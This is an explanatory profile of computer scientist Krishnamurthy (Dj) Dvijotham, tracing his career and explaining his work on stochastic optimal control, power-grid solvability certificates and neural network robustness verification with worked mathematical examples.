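# Krishnamurthy (Dj) Dvijotham: from optimal control and power grids to neural network verification

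## Who is Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, and which posts has Dvijotham held?

Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, who often signs papers as Dj Dvijotham, is a computer scientist and senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. He leads work on secure and trustworthy AI agents, which are models that use tools, such as a web browser, as well as write text. His doctorate was in control theory. He then spent a few years working on electric power grids, and from 2017 he worked mainly on mathematical proofs about the behaviour of neural networks.

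Dvijotham's current title appears in MATS's *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)*, an undated mentor page from a programme that trains newcomers to AI safety research. Stackforce's *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham*, a recruitment site's copy of a career profile, lists him in the post since August 2025, with eight months of service, so the copy dates from about April 2026. The evidence for his current job therefore runs only to spring 2026. Both pages place him in the San Francisco Bay Area, but *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, still lists him in London.

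Stackforce is also the only source for most of the exact dates in Dvijotham's career. It is a weak source because it mixes the copied entries with descriptions that its software infers. Institutional pages and Dvijotham's thesis confirm most of the posts, but hardly any of the months.

### Education and power grids, 2004 to 2017

According to Stackforce, Dvijotham studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology, Bombay, from 2004 to 2008, but no first-hand page confirms the institute. The closest evidence is in his doctoral thesis, *Automating Stochastic Control* (Dvijotham, 2014), where he thanks Soumen Chakrabarti and Subhasis Chaudhuri as undergraduate mentors and first research advisers without mentioning where they taught. The earliest paper listed in the online author index *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham* is from 2008 and concerns bounds on the partition function, a sum over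 all the states of a probabilistic model that is usually too large to compute. His later work on power grids and neural networks also bounds quantities that nobody can compute exactly.

Dvijotham did his doctorate in the Department of Computer Science and Engineering at the University of Washington in Seattle from 2008 to 2014. His advisers, Emanuel Todorov and Maryam Fazel, co-chaired his committee. He met Todorov, who worked on control, midway through his first year, before Todorov moved to Washington. Both were thinking about how to observe skilled behaviour and infer the cost function it minimises. Fazel, an electrical engineer, taught the convex optimisation course that gave Dvijotham many of the tools in his thesis, and she co-wrote the first paper of his doctorate with him. Evangelos Theodorou, then a postdoctoral researcher at Washington, also mentored him and collaborated with him.

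The thesis is on stochastic optimal control, which means choosing actions over time to minimize the expected total cost in a partly random system. It draws on both advisers' fields, and one chapter deals with electric power.

That chapter came from work at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where Misha Chertkov and Scott Backhaus hosted Dvijotham several times during the doctorate. Stackforce lists two stays, in spring 2011 and spring 2012, and says the first was on where to place energy storage in a grid. It also lists a summer internship in 2012 at NEC Laboratories America, on estimating the charge and health of lead-acid batteries in a microgrid (a small local grid). Dvijotham got to know Steven Low of Caltech through Los Alamos's conferences and seminars on smart grids, which led to the next job.

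Low became his postdoctoral mentor. The *People* page of Low's research group at Caltech lists Dvijotham as a postdoctoral researcher from 2014 to 2016 and DeepMind as where he went afterwards, but leaves out a year in between. At Caltech he worked on the control and optimisation of power grids. His co-authors on the papers that dblp lists from 2016 and 2017 include Low, Chertkov, Adam Wierman, with whom he studied price manipulation in electricity markets, and Enrique Mallada, who had been a postdoctoral researcher in the same group.

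Dvijotham spent the missing year at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Washington State. Stackforce lists him as a "Controls Engineer" in the laboratory's advanced controls team, but Aumen calls him a research scientist in *Mathematics prof wins NSF grant to help stabilize power grid*, a 2018 Washington State University news article. The article is about Bala Krishnamoorthy, a mathematician at the university who had started a project with Dvijotham the year before, on keeping voltages and power flows within safe limits when demand or wind power shifts. Aumen wrote for the university, not the laboratory, so her article confirms that he worked there but doesn't settle his official title. The collaboration continued for years after he left the laboratory, and dblp lists a 2024 paper by Dvijotham, Krishnamoorthy and two others.

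### DeepMind, Google and ServiceNow, since 2017

Dvijotham joined DeepMind in August 2017, according to Stackforce, and rose from research scientist to staff research scientist there. He also co-founded DeepMind's robust and verified AI team, according to MATS. The team's name also appears in a 2021 talk abstract hosted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, which credits joint work with several of the team's members. The team worked on neural network verification, which means proving that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a given set.

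*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), an article published by DeepMind, explains to general readers why the field exists. Software developers have long had good habits for testing and debugging, but these suit deep learning badly. The usual practice is to train a system on one set of data and test it on another, which measures average performance but can miss rare, serious failures. The article describes three ways to address the worst case as well: adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification.

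The DeepMind colleagues Dvijotham published with most often in these years were Pushmeet Kohli, Sven Gowal, Robert Stanforth and Jonathan Uesato. Rudy Bunel and M. Pawan Kumar joined them on many of the verification papers. Dvijotham was still publishing on power flow and voltage stability in power grids with Konstantin Turitsyn and Hung Nguyen in 2018 and 2019.

Dvijotham's posts between 2021 and 2024 are the hardest to date. According to Stackforce, Dvijotham moved from DeepMind to Google in October 2021 and stayed until June 2024, as a staff research scientist working on uncertainty estimation, synthetic data, formal verification and privacy. Stackforce also lists the same title at Google DeepMind from April 2023 to June 2024, so the two entries overlap by more than a year. Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain group to form Google DeepMind in April 2023, so the most likely explanation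 is that both entries describe one job whose employer changed its name. No institutional page confirms the 2021 move, but the publication record is consistent with it. From 2022 on, dblp lists new co-authors such as Nicholas Carlini, who works on attacks against AI models, and Abhradeep Thakurta, who works on privacy. MATS also credits Dvijotham with research that Google has used in the Android Play Store, YouTube and Gemini, though it does not link particular papers to particular products.

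In June 2024 he left for ServiceNow Research, part of a company that makes software businesses use to run their IT and customer service. Stackforce gives his title as research lead for safety and security, and MATS credits him with founding the AI security research team. ServiceNow's *Securing AI for the enterprise*, published in 2024, introduces a "reliable and secure AI team", which appears to be the same group. The team's stated mission was to make AI secure, private and reliable through adversarial testing, practical safeguards and "mathematically certified algorithms". The text doesn't name the team's founder or members, so it confirms that the team existed but not Dvijotham's role in it.

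The DoomArena paper is better evidence of his time there. It presents a framework for testing the security of AI agents and appeared at a conference in 2025. ServiceNow AI Research's *AI Security* lists him last among the paper's twelve authors. The others include Alexandre Drouin, Alexandre Lacoste, Léo Boisvert and Maryam Fazel, who co-chaired his thesis committee eleven years earlier.

He returned to Google DeepMind in August 2025. The table lists all his posts in order. The months come only from Stackforce, and the last column shows what other sources confirm.

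| Dates | Post | Confirmed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | Indian Institute of Technology, Bombay: bachelor's degree | Nothing first-hand |
| Sep 2008–Mar 2014 | University of Washington: doctoral student | Degree, advisers and year, by Dvijotham |
| Apr–Jun 2011, Mar–Jun 2012 | Los Alamos National Laboratory: graduate research assistant | Repeated stays, by Dvijotham |
| Jul–Sep 2012 | NEC Laboratories America: research intern | Nothing first-hand |
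| May–Jul 2014 | University of Washington, then New Mexico Consortium: two short research posts | Nothing first-hand |
| Aug 2014–Jul 2016 | Caltech: postdoctoral fellow | Post and years, by Caltech |
| Aug 2016–Jul 2017 | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory: controls engineer | Employer, by Aumen, with the title "research scientist" |
| Aug 2017–Oct 2021 | DeepMind: research scientist, senior from Oct 2018, staff from Oct 2020 | Employer and team, by MATS |
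| Oct 2021–Jun 2024 | Google, and from Apr 2023 also Google DeepMind: staff research scientist | Google DeepMind, without dates, by dblp |
| Jun 2024–Jul 2025 | ServiceNow Research: research lead, safety and security | Employer and team, by MATS |
| Since Aug 2025 | Google DeepMind: senior staff research scientist | Title, by MATS |

### Four ideas from optimisation

Dvijotham applied the same mathematics to control, power grids and neural networks. Readers need to know four terms from it.

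Solving an *optimisation problem* means choosing the values of some variables to make a quantity, called the objective, as small or as large as possible within given limits, called constraints. For example, grid operators decide every day how much each power station should generate. Their objective is to minimise cost, and their constraints are that supply must meet demand and no line may be overloaded.

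A *convex problem* is an optimisation problem in which every local optimum is a global one, so standard algorithms can find the best answer. For example, the graph of x² − 6x + 11 is a single valley with its lowest point at x = 3, where the value is 2. An algorithm that takes small steps downhill will get there from any starting point. The function x⁴ − 3x² + x is not convex, and its graph has two valleys. Starting from x = 2, the same algorithm will stop near x = 1.13, at a value of about −1.07, and miss the lower minimum of about −3.51 near x = −1.30.

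When the objective is to be minimized, two geometric conditions are enough to rule out such traps. Every point on the straight line between any two permitted choices must also be permitted, and the graph of the objective must never rise above a straight line drawn between two of its points. In the thesis, Dvijotham gives a practical reason for wanting problems in this convex form. Rules of thumb for designing a controller need careful tuning by someone experienced with the system. Once the design problem is convex, tuning matters much less, and an engineer can run a standard algorithm as a black box.

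Many problems are not convex. One way to handle them is to solve a *relaxation*, an easier problem that allows every solution of the original and more, so its optimum bounds the true one. Suppose a van can carry 10 tonnes and there are two machines to move, each weighing 6 tonnes. Only one machine fits, so the heaviest possible load is 6 tonnes. In the relaxed problem, the machines can be cut into pieces, so the heaviest load is 10 tonnes. The relaxed problem also allows every real load, so no real load can exceed 10 tonnes.

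A bound of this kind can be too loose to help. If the van must cross a bridge that bears 11 tonnes of cargo, the bound of 10 proves that the crossing is safe. If the bridge bears only 8 tonnes, the crossing is still safe because the true maximum is 6, but the bound cannot prove it. According to the abstract of the 2021 talk at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a verification algorithm is tight if it can prove a property whenever the property is true, and the field's persistent difficulty is making algorithms that are both tight and able to handle large networks.

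A *certificate* is a mathematical object that proves a property holds. It should be easy for anyone to check, though it may be hard to find. For the claim that x² − 6x + 11 never falls below 2, a certificate is the same expression rewritten as (x − 3)² + 2. Anyone can multiply it out to confirm that the two are equal, and a square is never negative, so the claim holds for every x. Testing a million values of x would not prove the claim, because all the other values would remain unchecked.

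## What did Dvijotham contribute to optimal control and to power grids?

In stochastic optimal control, an engineer writes down a cost function and an algorithm finds the controller. Dvijotham's thesis begins by explaining why this approach has not spread widely in practice. One reason is the amount of computation it needs. Dynamic programming, the only method that works for control problems in general, stores a number for every state the system can be in. With 100 possible values per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 states and a system with six has a trillion. Another reason is that real machines are hard to describe in equations. It is also hard to find out how much detail a task needs when even one fixed model takes so long to solve.

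The engineer also has to specify the right cost function. An animator, for example, wants a walk that looks human, but nobody has a formula for that. A simple cost function, such as a fixed penalty until the system reaches its goal, gives an algorithm little guidance.

### Todorov's linearly solvable problems

Much of the thesis builds on a class of control problems that Todorov, one of Dvijotham's advisers, had devised. In any control problem, the cost-to-go of a state, written v, is the expected total cost from that state onwards if the controller acts as well as possible. In the Bellman equation, v equals the smallest achievable sum of the immediate cost and the expected v at the next state. Finding that sum means searching over all possible actions at every state, which makes the equation nonlinear.

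Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, removed the search by changing what counts as an action. In a linearly solvable Markov decision process (LMDP), the system moves at random even when nobody controls it, and p is the probability of each possible next state. The controller replaces p with probabilities of its own, u, and pays for the change. The price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

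KL(u‖p) = Σ u log(u/p), summed over the possible next states.

The control cost is zero if the controller leaves the motion alone (u = p), and it rises as u moves away from p. The controller cannot make a move that is impossible under p. Each state x also has a running cost q(x), which the engineer can choose freely.

Now let z = exp(−v), so that z is large where the cost-to-go is small. Todorov showed that the best u is always proportional to p times z. Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives

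z(x) = exp(−q(x)) × the average of z over the next states, weighted by p.

The search has gone, and the equation is linear in z.

Suppose that a system starts in a state with no running cost and, left alone, moves to goal 1 or goal 2 with probability 1/2 each. Goal 1 has a cost of 0 and goal 2 has a cost of ln 4, or about 1.39. Then z is 1 at goal 1 and 1/4 at goal 2. At the starting state, z is the average of these, 0.625, so v = −ln 0.625, or about 0.47. The best controller reaches goal 1 with probability (1/2 × 1)/0.625 = 0.8. It still reaches goal 2 with probability 0.2, because forcing the system to goal 1 every time would have a KL divergence cost of ln 2, or about 0.69. Leaving the system alone would also have an average cost of about 0.69.

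On a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov used this method to find shortest paths about five times faster than dynamic programming did. But the linear equation still has one unknown per state, so the trillion states remain a problem. Dvijotham also points out an odd feature of the version for continuous motion. Noise and control must act on the system in the same directions, and the noisier the system is, the smaller the penalty for controlling it.

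### Learning costs and handling risk

Costs can be difficult to write down. Inverse optimal control instead infers the cost that a skilled performer is minimising from demonstrations. Earlier methods guessed a cost, solved the whole control problem for it, compared the result with the demonstrations and tried again. Dvijotham's first contribution was a method that avoids these repeated solutions when the problem is an LMDP.

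In the example above, suppose an observer knows that the uncontrolled odds are even and sees the controller reach goal 1 in 80% of trials. The best u is proportional to p times z, so z must be four times as large at goal 1 as at goal 2, which means the cost at goal 2 must be ln 4 higher. In larger problems, the algorithm searches for the v that makes the observed moves most probable, which is a convex problem. The linear Bellman equation then gives the running costs directly from v.

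Dvijotham tested the method on an inverted pendulum, where the task was to bring the pendulum upright at low speed. The controller it recovered had an average cost of 13.06 and was indistinguishable from the best possible one. Controllers from a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng and a 2008 method by Syed and colleagues had average costs of 41.15 and 57.21. The comparison favoured the new method because the pendulum problem was linearly solvable and the older methods had to choose from a coarse set of actions to keep their running time down. In a grid world with obstacles, an ordinary control problem, both older methods recovered the best controller exactly. The new method's controller had a cost 6% above the best on a small grid and 0.3% above it on a large one, but the new method was the fastest of those compared.

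A second addition dealt with risk, since two controllers can have the same average cost even though one of them occasionally fails badly. In *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) started from a standard risk-sensitive objective, (1/α) log E[exp(α × cost)], where E means the expected value. A positive α makes the controller cautious, and a negative α makes it seek risk. For example, a gamble that costs 0 or 4 with equal probability has an average cost of 2, but it counts as about 2.87 when α = 0.5 and as about 1.13 when α = −0.5. As α approaches zero, the problem becomes an ordinary LMDP.

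To keep the Bellman equation linear, Dvijotham and Todorov had to replace the KL divergence with a broader family of measures, the Rényi divergences. They also proved that, for positive α, the problem is equivalent to a game against an adversary who tries to raise the cost, and that a larger α means a stronger adversary. In the thesis, Dvijotham illustrates the effect with a task in which a driver tries to get as high as possible on ground with two hills. The higher hill is steep, so a small disturbance there can send the driver back down. The risk-seeking controller spent more time on the higher hill, the cautious one spent more time on the lower, gentler hill, and the neutral one split its time about evenly.

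### Making the search for a controller convex

These methods still need a value for every state, or a good approximation to one. An alternative is to fix the form of the controller and search only for its settings. For example, the control u might be a setting k multiplied by some measured feature φ of the state, such as a robot's tilt. Usually this search is not convex. Dvijotham proved that it becomes convex under three conditions:

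- Gaussian noise must act on every control input.
- The objective must be the expected exponential of α times the total cost, with a positive α.
- The control cost must be quadratic, Ru²/2 for a single input, and αR must be at least 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. With several inputs, R and the noise variance become matrices and the condition is αR ⪰ Σ⁻¹.

The system's dynamics and the costs of its states can be almost anything. In the proof, let y be the control plus the noise, which is what the system receives. Once y is fixed, the system's path doesn't depend on the setting k, so k affects only the probability of that y and the cost of control. Together these contribute (αR − 1/σ²)k²φ²/2 and a term linear in k to the exponent. If αR is at least 1/σ², the exponent is convex in k, and taking the exponential and integrating over y preserve convexity.

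The drawback is that the designer can't freely choose the attitude to risk. If R = 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, α must be at least 4. A designer who wants the lowest average cost, or who has a very precise machine, must either solve a different problem from the intended one or add noise on purpose. Dvijotham pointed out that the theorem also covers training a neural network, provided that noise enters every layer and the loss is exponentiated in the same way. The thesis presents this formulation but includes no experiment to test it.

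For linear systems, Dvijotham developed and tested another convex method. The relationship between disturbances and the system's states depends on the controller's settings in a complicated way, but its inverse is linear in those settings, so he minimised a measure of the inverse instead. The tests used 100 randomly generated systems, each with five coupled unstable parts and limits on which measurements each controller could use. The convex method consistently beat a standard non-convex one at limiting the worst-case effect of disturbances. It lost most of the trials at limiting the average effect, although it came within 2% in more than 70% of them.

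The thesis ends with a plan to learn the cost and the controller together from demonstrations. Dvijotham calls these ideas preliminary and says nobody has tested them extensively. He also reports that the version of the convex algorithm that needs no model of the system converged slowly in early experiments. The power grid studies, which came before the convex methods and helped inspire them, used simpler heuristics.

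### Storage and frequency on a grid with wind power

Both studies used a model of the Bonneville Power Administration's transmission network in Washington and Oregon. The model had 2,209 nodes, which are the points where lines, generators and loads connect. The network had a lot of wind power, whose output can change quickly and send power along unexpected routes.

The storage study was about where to put large batteries. Dvijotham began by allowing a battery at every node and took 100 periods from 2012, each about two hours long, including some with sharp changes in wind. For each period, an algorithm scheduled the generators and batteries every five minutes and calculated how much storage each node needed. The procedure then removed the nodes that needed little and repeated the calculation until the result stopped improving. After about ten minutes of computing, 37 sites remained.

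Placing the batteries at the wind farms and at the connections to neighbouring grids, where most of the fluctuations begin, required twice as much total capacity. Dvijotham suggests that the chosen nodes sit at junctions where a battery can redirect flows as well as absorb them. The saving is relative to that one obvious alternative, and the 37 sites are not guaranteed to be the best. The study assumed perfect forecasts over each period and used the DC power flow equations, a linear approximation of how power moves through a grid. Forecast errors could change the amount of storage needed, though Dvijotham expected the locations to change less.

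The frequency study covered shorter timescales. A North American grid runs at 60 hertz, and its frequency drops when demand exceeds generation. Generators normally respond to the frequency themselves within seconds, and a central controller makes slower corrections over minutes. Dvijotham proposed that a central computer calculate each generator's settings in advance, using many possible wind patterns. Each generator would then respond to the frequency and to the power flowing on adjacent lines, without real-time communication.

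For the test, he chose an hour in February 2010 when wind power was changing fast and created 26 versions of it by adding random errors to the wind speeds. He used 8 to design the controller and the other 18 to check it. With feedback on frequency alone, the worst deviations in those 18 were 0.1 to 0.2 hertz, which he considered unacceptable. Adding feedback on line flows, but choosing its settings separately, barely helped. When he optimised all the settings together, the deviations fell to about 0.01 hertz.

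Dvijotham offers two explanations without deciding between them. Line flows may signal a local shortage to the nearest generators, or the optimisation may have learned how errors in the wind forecast affect those flows. More seriously, the model moved from one steady state to the next and left out the fast swings in between. He says simulating those swings is necessary to find out whether the scheme is stable.

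### When do the power flow equations have a solution?

The exact equations for alternating current are quadratic in the voltages. Operators set how much power enters and leaves the grid at each node, but for some settings no voltages satisfy the equations, a problem that linear approximations can hide. According to *Solvability regions of affinely parameterized quadratic equations* (Dvijotham, Nguyen and Turitsyn, 2017), the voltages then drop rapidly, equipment disconnects, and part or all of the grid blacks out.

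Operators can check a single setting by trying to solve the equations, but because wind and solar output is uncertain, they need to check a range of settings at once. In 2015, while Dvijotham was at Caltech, he and Turitsyn developed a method that could check a range someone had already proposed, but each check required solving a large optimisation problem. The 2017 paper, from his time at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gives a formula that produces the range itself.

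The equation x = p + x² illustrates the idea, with p standing for the power setting and x for the voltages. The quadratic formula shows that a real solution exists only if p is at most 0.25. A real grid has no such formula, so suppose that none is available here. If x is between 0 and 0.4, then p + x² is between p and p + 0.16. When p is between 0 and 0.24, this result is also between 0 and 0.4, so the function p + x² maps the interval into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous map from such an interval into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point x = p + x², so a solution exists, and we can prove this without calculating it.

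The theorem also holds in many dimensions, where a solid region without dents or holes replaces the interval. Dvijotham and colleagues start from a setting with a known solution and guarantee another solution within a distance r of it whenever

rh + g + e/r ≤ 1.

Here h measures the strength of the quadratic terms, e measures how badly the old solution fits the new setting, and g measures how much the linear part of the equations has changed. In the example, the known solution is x = 0 at p = 0, so h = 1, g = 0 and e is the size of p. With r = 0.4, the formula certifies every p from −0.24 to 0.24.

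The formula gives this certainty but leaves out some safe settings. Every p from −0.56 to 0.24 has a solution within 0.4 of zero, but the formula misses those below −0.24. Values between 0.24 and 0.25 also have solutions, but these are further from zero, so certifying them takes a larger r. For cases like this one, in which the setting changes only the constant term, Dvijotham and colleagues proved that enlarging the certified region by a factor of at most three is enough to include every setting with a solution within the chosen distance.

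They tested the method on an 18-node distribution network by moving away from the starting point in 10,000 random directions. In most directions, their region reached at least twice as far as the best earlier region. In some directions it extended more than 80% of the way to an outer limit past which no solution exists, and in others it stopped well short of that limit.

*Convex Restriction of Power Flow Feasible Sets* (Lee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018), which Dvijotham co-wrote, developed the idea into a more practical tool. A convex restriction is a convex region that contains only safe settings, meaning those for which a steady state exists and keeps the voltages and other quantities within their limits. A relaxation surrounds the safe set instead, so optimizing over it may give a setting that the grid can't achieve.

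The method starts from the grid's current operating point and draws a box of possible voltages and phase angles around it. It replaces each nonlinear term in the equations with simple upper and lower bounds and checks the extremes at the corners of the box. If the bounds show that the equations map the box into itself, a solution exists inside. Because the size of the box can vary, the method can certify more settings than it could with a fixed box. All the conditions are convex, and their number grows in proportion to the size of the grid.

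Lee and colleagues compared the restriction with the true safe set on test grids of 9 to 118 nodes, changing two power settings at a time. The boundaries of the two sets nearly coincided in some places and were clearly apart in others. In *Feasible Path Identification in Optimal Power Flow with Sequential Convex Restriction* (2019), Lee, Turitsyn, Molzahn and Roald later extended the theorem to include limits on the power each line can carry.

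Los Alamos National Laboratory also used convex restrictions in a project on emergency controls for the US grid and lists three of Dvijotham's papers among its publications. In simulations, the project's methods did better than conventional schemes that disconnect customers when the voltage falls. The project combined convex restrictions with relaxations and machine learning, so the result does not show how much the restrictions contributed.

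## How did Dvijotham and colleagues try to prove that neural networks behave correctly?

Testing can find failures in a neural network, but it cannot show that there are none. A common test for an image classifier is to search for adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where such a search missed a failure. A standard search that took 200 steps and restarted ten times found no way to make a small network misclassify a picture of a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limits that made the network classify the picture as a two.

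At DeepMind, Dvijotham looked for proofs that cover every permitted change, including those that no attack has tried.

### Searching for the largest violation

In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018), Dvijotham, Stanforth, Gowal, Timothy Mann and Pushmeet Kohli turned verification into an optimisation problem. Suppose a network's output must stay below some limit. The problem is to find the largest violation, meaning the output minus the limit, over all permitted inputs. If it is below zero, the property holds for every permitted input. Finding the largest violation exactly is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They therefore used a relaxation to compute an upper bound on it. If the bound is below zero, the largest violation is too.

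For example, suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. The neurons receive a = x and b = −x, called their pre-activations. Each neuron then applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The output is y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), which equals x without its sign, so its true maximum is 1. An engineer wants to prove that y always stays below 1.5.

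The method starts by finding a range for every quantity, and here a and b both lie between −1 and 1. It then drops the equations a = x and b = −x, so that a, b and x can vary independently within their ranges. In place of each equation, it adds a term to the objective, made of a number called a multiplier times the amount by which the equation fails:

ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) + μ₁(a − x) + μ₂(b + x).

When the real network runs, both equations hold, so the added terms are zero and the expression equals y. Its maximum is therefore at least the true maximum of y for any multipliers. This technique is called Lagrangian relaxation, and finding the multipliers that give the lowest bound is the dual problem.

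If both multipliers are zero, a and b can both be 1, and the bound is 2. This is too high to prove the property, because x is allowed to be 1 for one neuron and −1 for the other. If both multipliers are −1/2, the terms containing x cancel. Each neuron then contributes ReLU(a) − a/2, or the same expression in b, which is at most 1/2. The bound is therefore 1, so y stays below 1.5. The two multipliers are a certificate, since anyone can use them to repeat the short calculation. A bad choice of multipliers loosens the bound but doesn't make it false. For example, setting both to 1 gives a bound of 4, which is too high to prove the property.

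The same steps work in a large network because the relaxed problem splits into many small ones that are easy to solve. The dual problem is convex, so an algorithm can keep improving the multipliers, and stopping it early still gives a valid bound. The method worked for any feedforward network, in which information flows only from input to output. Earlier researchers had used duality only for particular activation functions or for networks with one hidden layer.

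Dvijotham and colleagues gave each method 300 seconds for every combination of an image and a wrong label. For classifiers with smooth activation functions, their bounds nearly matched the best attacks when each pixel could change by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. A rival method gave useful bounds only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden neurons. They also tested a network that predicted whether a software project would receive more than 40 updates within 250 days. They bounded how many times an attacker who altered the network's inputs by up to 3% could make the prediction switch.

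The method was weaker against larger changes. Other researchers had already proved robustness to changes of about 26 brightness levels, but for networks they had trained with the proof in mind.

### Training a network together with its proof

Verification can't prove a property that a network doesn't have, and it doesn't show how to fix the network. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) therefore trained two networks at once. The predictor classified images, and the verifier estimated the multipliers from the predictor's internal values. The verifier's mistakes could only loosen the bound, not make it invalid. During training, the predictor learned to fit its data and lower the bound, while the verifier learned to supply better multipliers.

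On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this method proved that the error rate could not exceed 4.44% when each pixel changed by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier method by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had a bound of 5.82%. The new method matched the older one's performance after 6 minutes of training, while the older one took 5 hours on slightly weaker hardware. The guarantee came with a greater loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network got 51.36% of unaltered photographs wrong, compared with 26.27% for an ordinary network of the same design, and the proven limit on its errors was 73.33% for changes of up to 0.03.

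In one comparison, Dvijotham and colleagues replaced the verifier network with multipliers that were always zero. The bound rose only from 4.44% to 5.00% on MNIST and from 70.79% to 72.21% on CIFAR-10, in runs that put all the weight on verification. Much of the benefit evidently came from training the predictor to be verifiable.

Gowal, Dvijotham and Stanforth, with Rudy Bunel, Jonathan Uesato, Kohli and others, extended this work with interval bound propagation. The technique calculates a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. For a layer that computes Wx + b, it stores the input intervals as midpoints m and half-widths r. The output intervals then have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. To pass the intervals through a ReLU, the technique applies the function to both ends of each one.

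In the two-neuron example, both neurons have outputs between 0 and 1, so the bound on y is 2, the same as with zero multipliers, because the intervals don't record that the neurons move in opposite directions. However, training can produce weights for which this imprecision is small. The training penalty used the worst case that the intervals allowed, with the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest for every other class. Gowal and colleagues found that they had to start training with no change to the input allowed, then slowly increase the allowed change.

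Their method was simple and fast. One pass through the MNIST training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a later version of Kolter and Wong's method. The table shows the verified error, the share of test images for which an exact solver could not prove that the classification stays correct.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Best earlier verified error | With interval training |
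|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |

The intervals alone were nearly as good as the exact solver. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, they gave a verified error of 8.21%, compared with the solver's 8.05%. The older method was still better on CIFAR-10 for small changes of up to 2/255.

Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on shrunken photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They proved that its error rate was at most 93.87% for changes of up to 1/255, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. This was the first such guarantee on ImageNet, but the network misclassified 84.04% of unaltered photographs, while an ordinary network misclassified 48.84%.

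### The convex relaxation barrier

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues proved that many verification methods, including Dvijotham's dual method, cannot beat the best bound available from relaxing each neuron separately. Better multipliers can bring the dual method up to that limit but not past it.

A small change to the earlier example shows the problem. Let y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), with x again between −1 and 1, so y is never above zero. The tightest convex relaxation of the first neuron allows any output between the graph of ReLU and the straight line joining the graph's endpoints. At x = 0, that line has a height of 1/2, while the second neuron's output can be zero. The bound on y is therefore 1/2, and no choice of multipliers can prove that y stays below 0.25.

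To test how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best possible bounds of this kind. On one MNIST network, trained on adversarial examples but without a verifier, attacks with changes of up to 0.1 caused errors on 15.86% of the images. The best relaxation proved only that the error rate was at most 61.59%. An exact solver with an hour per problem placed the true rate between 16.25% and 34.37%, so most of the gap came from the relaxation. The gap was much smaller for a network trained to be verifiable, where the bound was 17.24% and the true rate was 14.45%.

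Salman and colleagues accepted that the barrier does not necessarily prevent verified training, and gave interval bound propagation as an example. The objection is therefore strongest for networks already trained in the usual way.

One response to the barrier, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), describes a tighter relaxation that still treats neurons one at a time. It also reports a fast algorithm that did better than the best possible method limited by the barrier.

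Dvijotham's own reply was *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020). A semidefinite relaxation tracks the products of pairs of neurons' values, so it retains some information about how they vary together. Researchers already knew that this gave better bounds, but standard solvers would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 neurons. The new algorithm never stores the full table of products. It uses calculations similar to running the network forwards and backwards, and its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. As with the 2018 method, a user can stop it early and still have a valid bound.

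The team tested networks that had not been trained for verification. On MNIST, the share of images with a proof of robustness rose from 0.4% with a linear relaxation to 87.8% with the team's method. Attacks failed on 95.2%, so the share of images that were actually robust was between those last two figures. On CIFAR-10, the proven share rose from 5.8% to 39.6%, and attacks failed on 53.0%. A single proof could take three hours, and the bounds became looser as the networks grew. For a larger CIFAR-10 network, the proven share was 32.8%, although attacks failed on 64.0%. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that larger networks would need improvements to the relaxation or the solver.

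Another way past the barrier is branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases. In the example y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), an algorithm can treat negative and positive values of x separately. Both neurons are then linear in each half, so the bound falls to the true maximum of zero. Branch and bound can eventually give an exact answer, but the number of cases may double with every neuron it splits.

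### Guarantees from a majority vote

All these methods follow calculations through a network's layers, which becomes harder as the network grows. Randomized smoothing avoids that step. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. The guarantee applies to the result of the vote rather than to the classifier itself, which can be any size.

A small change to the image only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so a class with a large majority cannot suddenly lose it. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that, if the winning class has probability p above one half, no change smaller than

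R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

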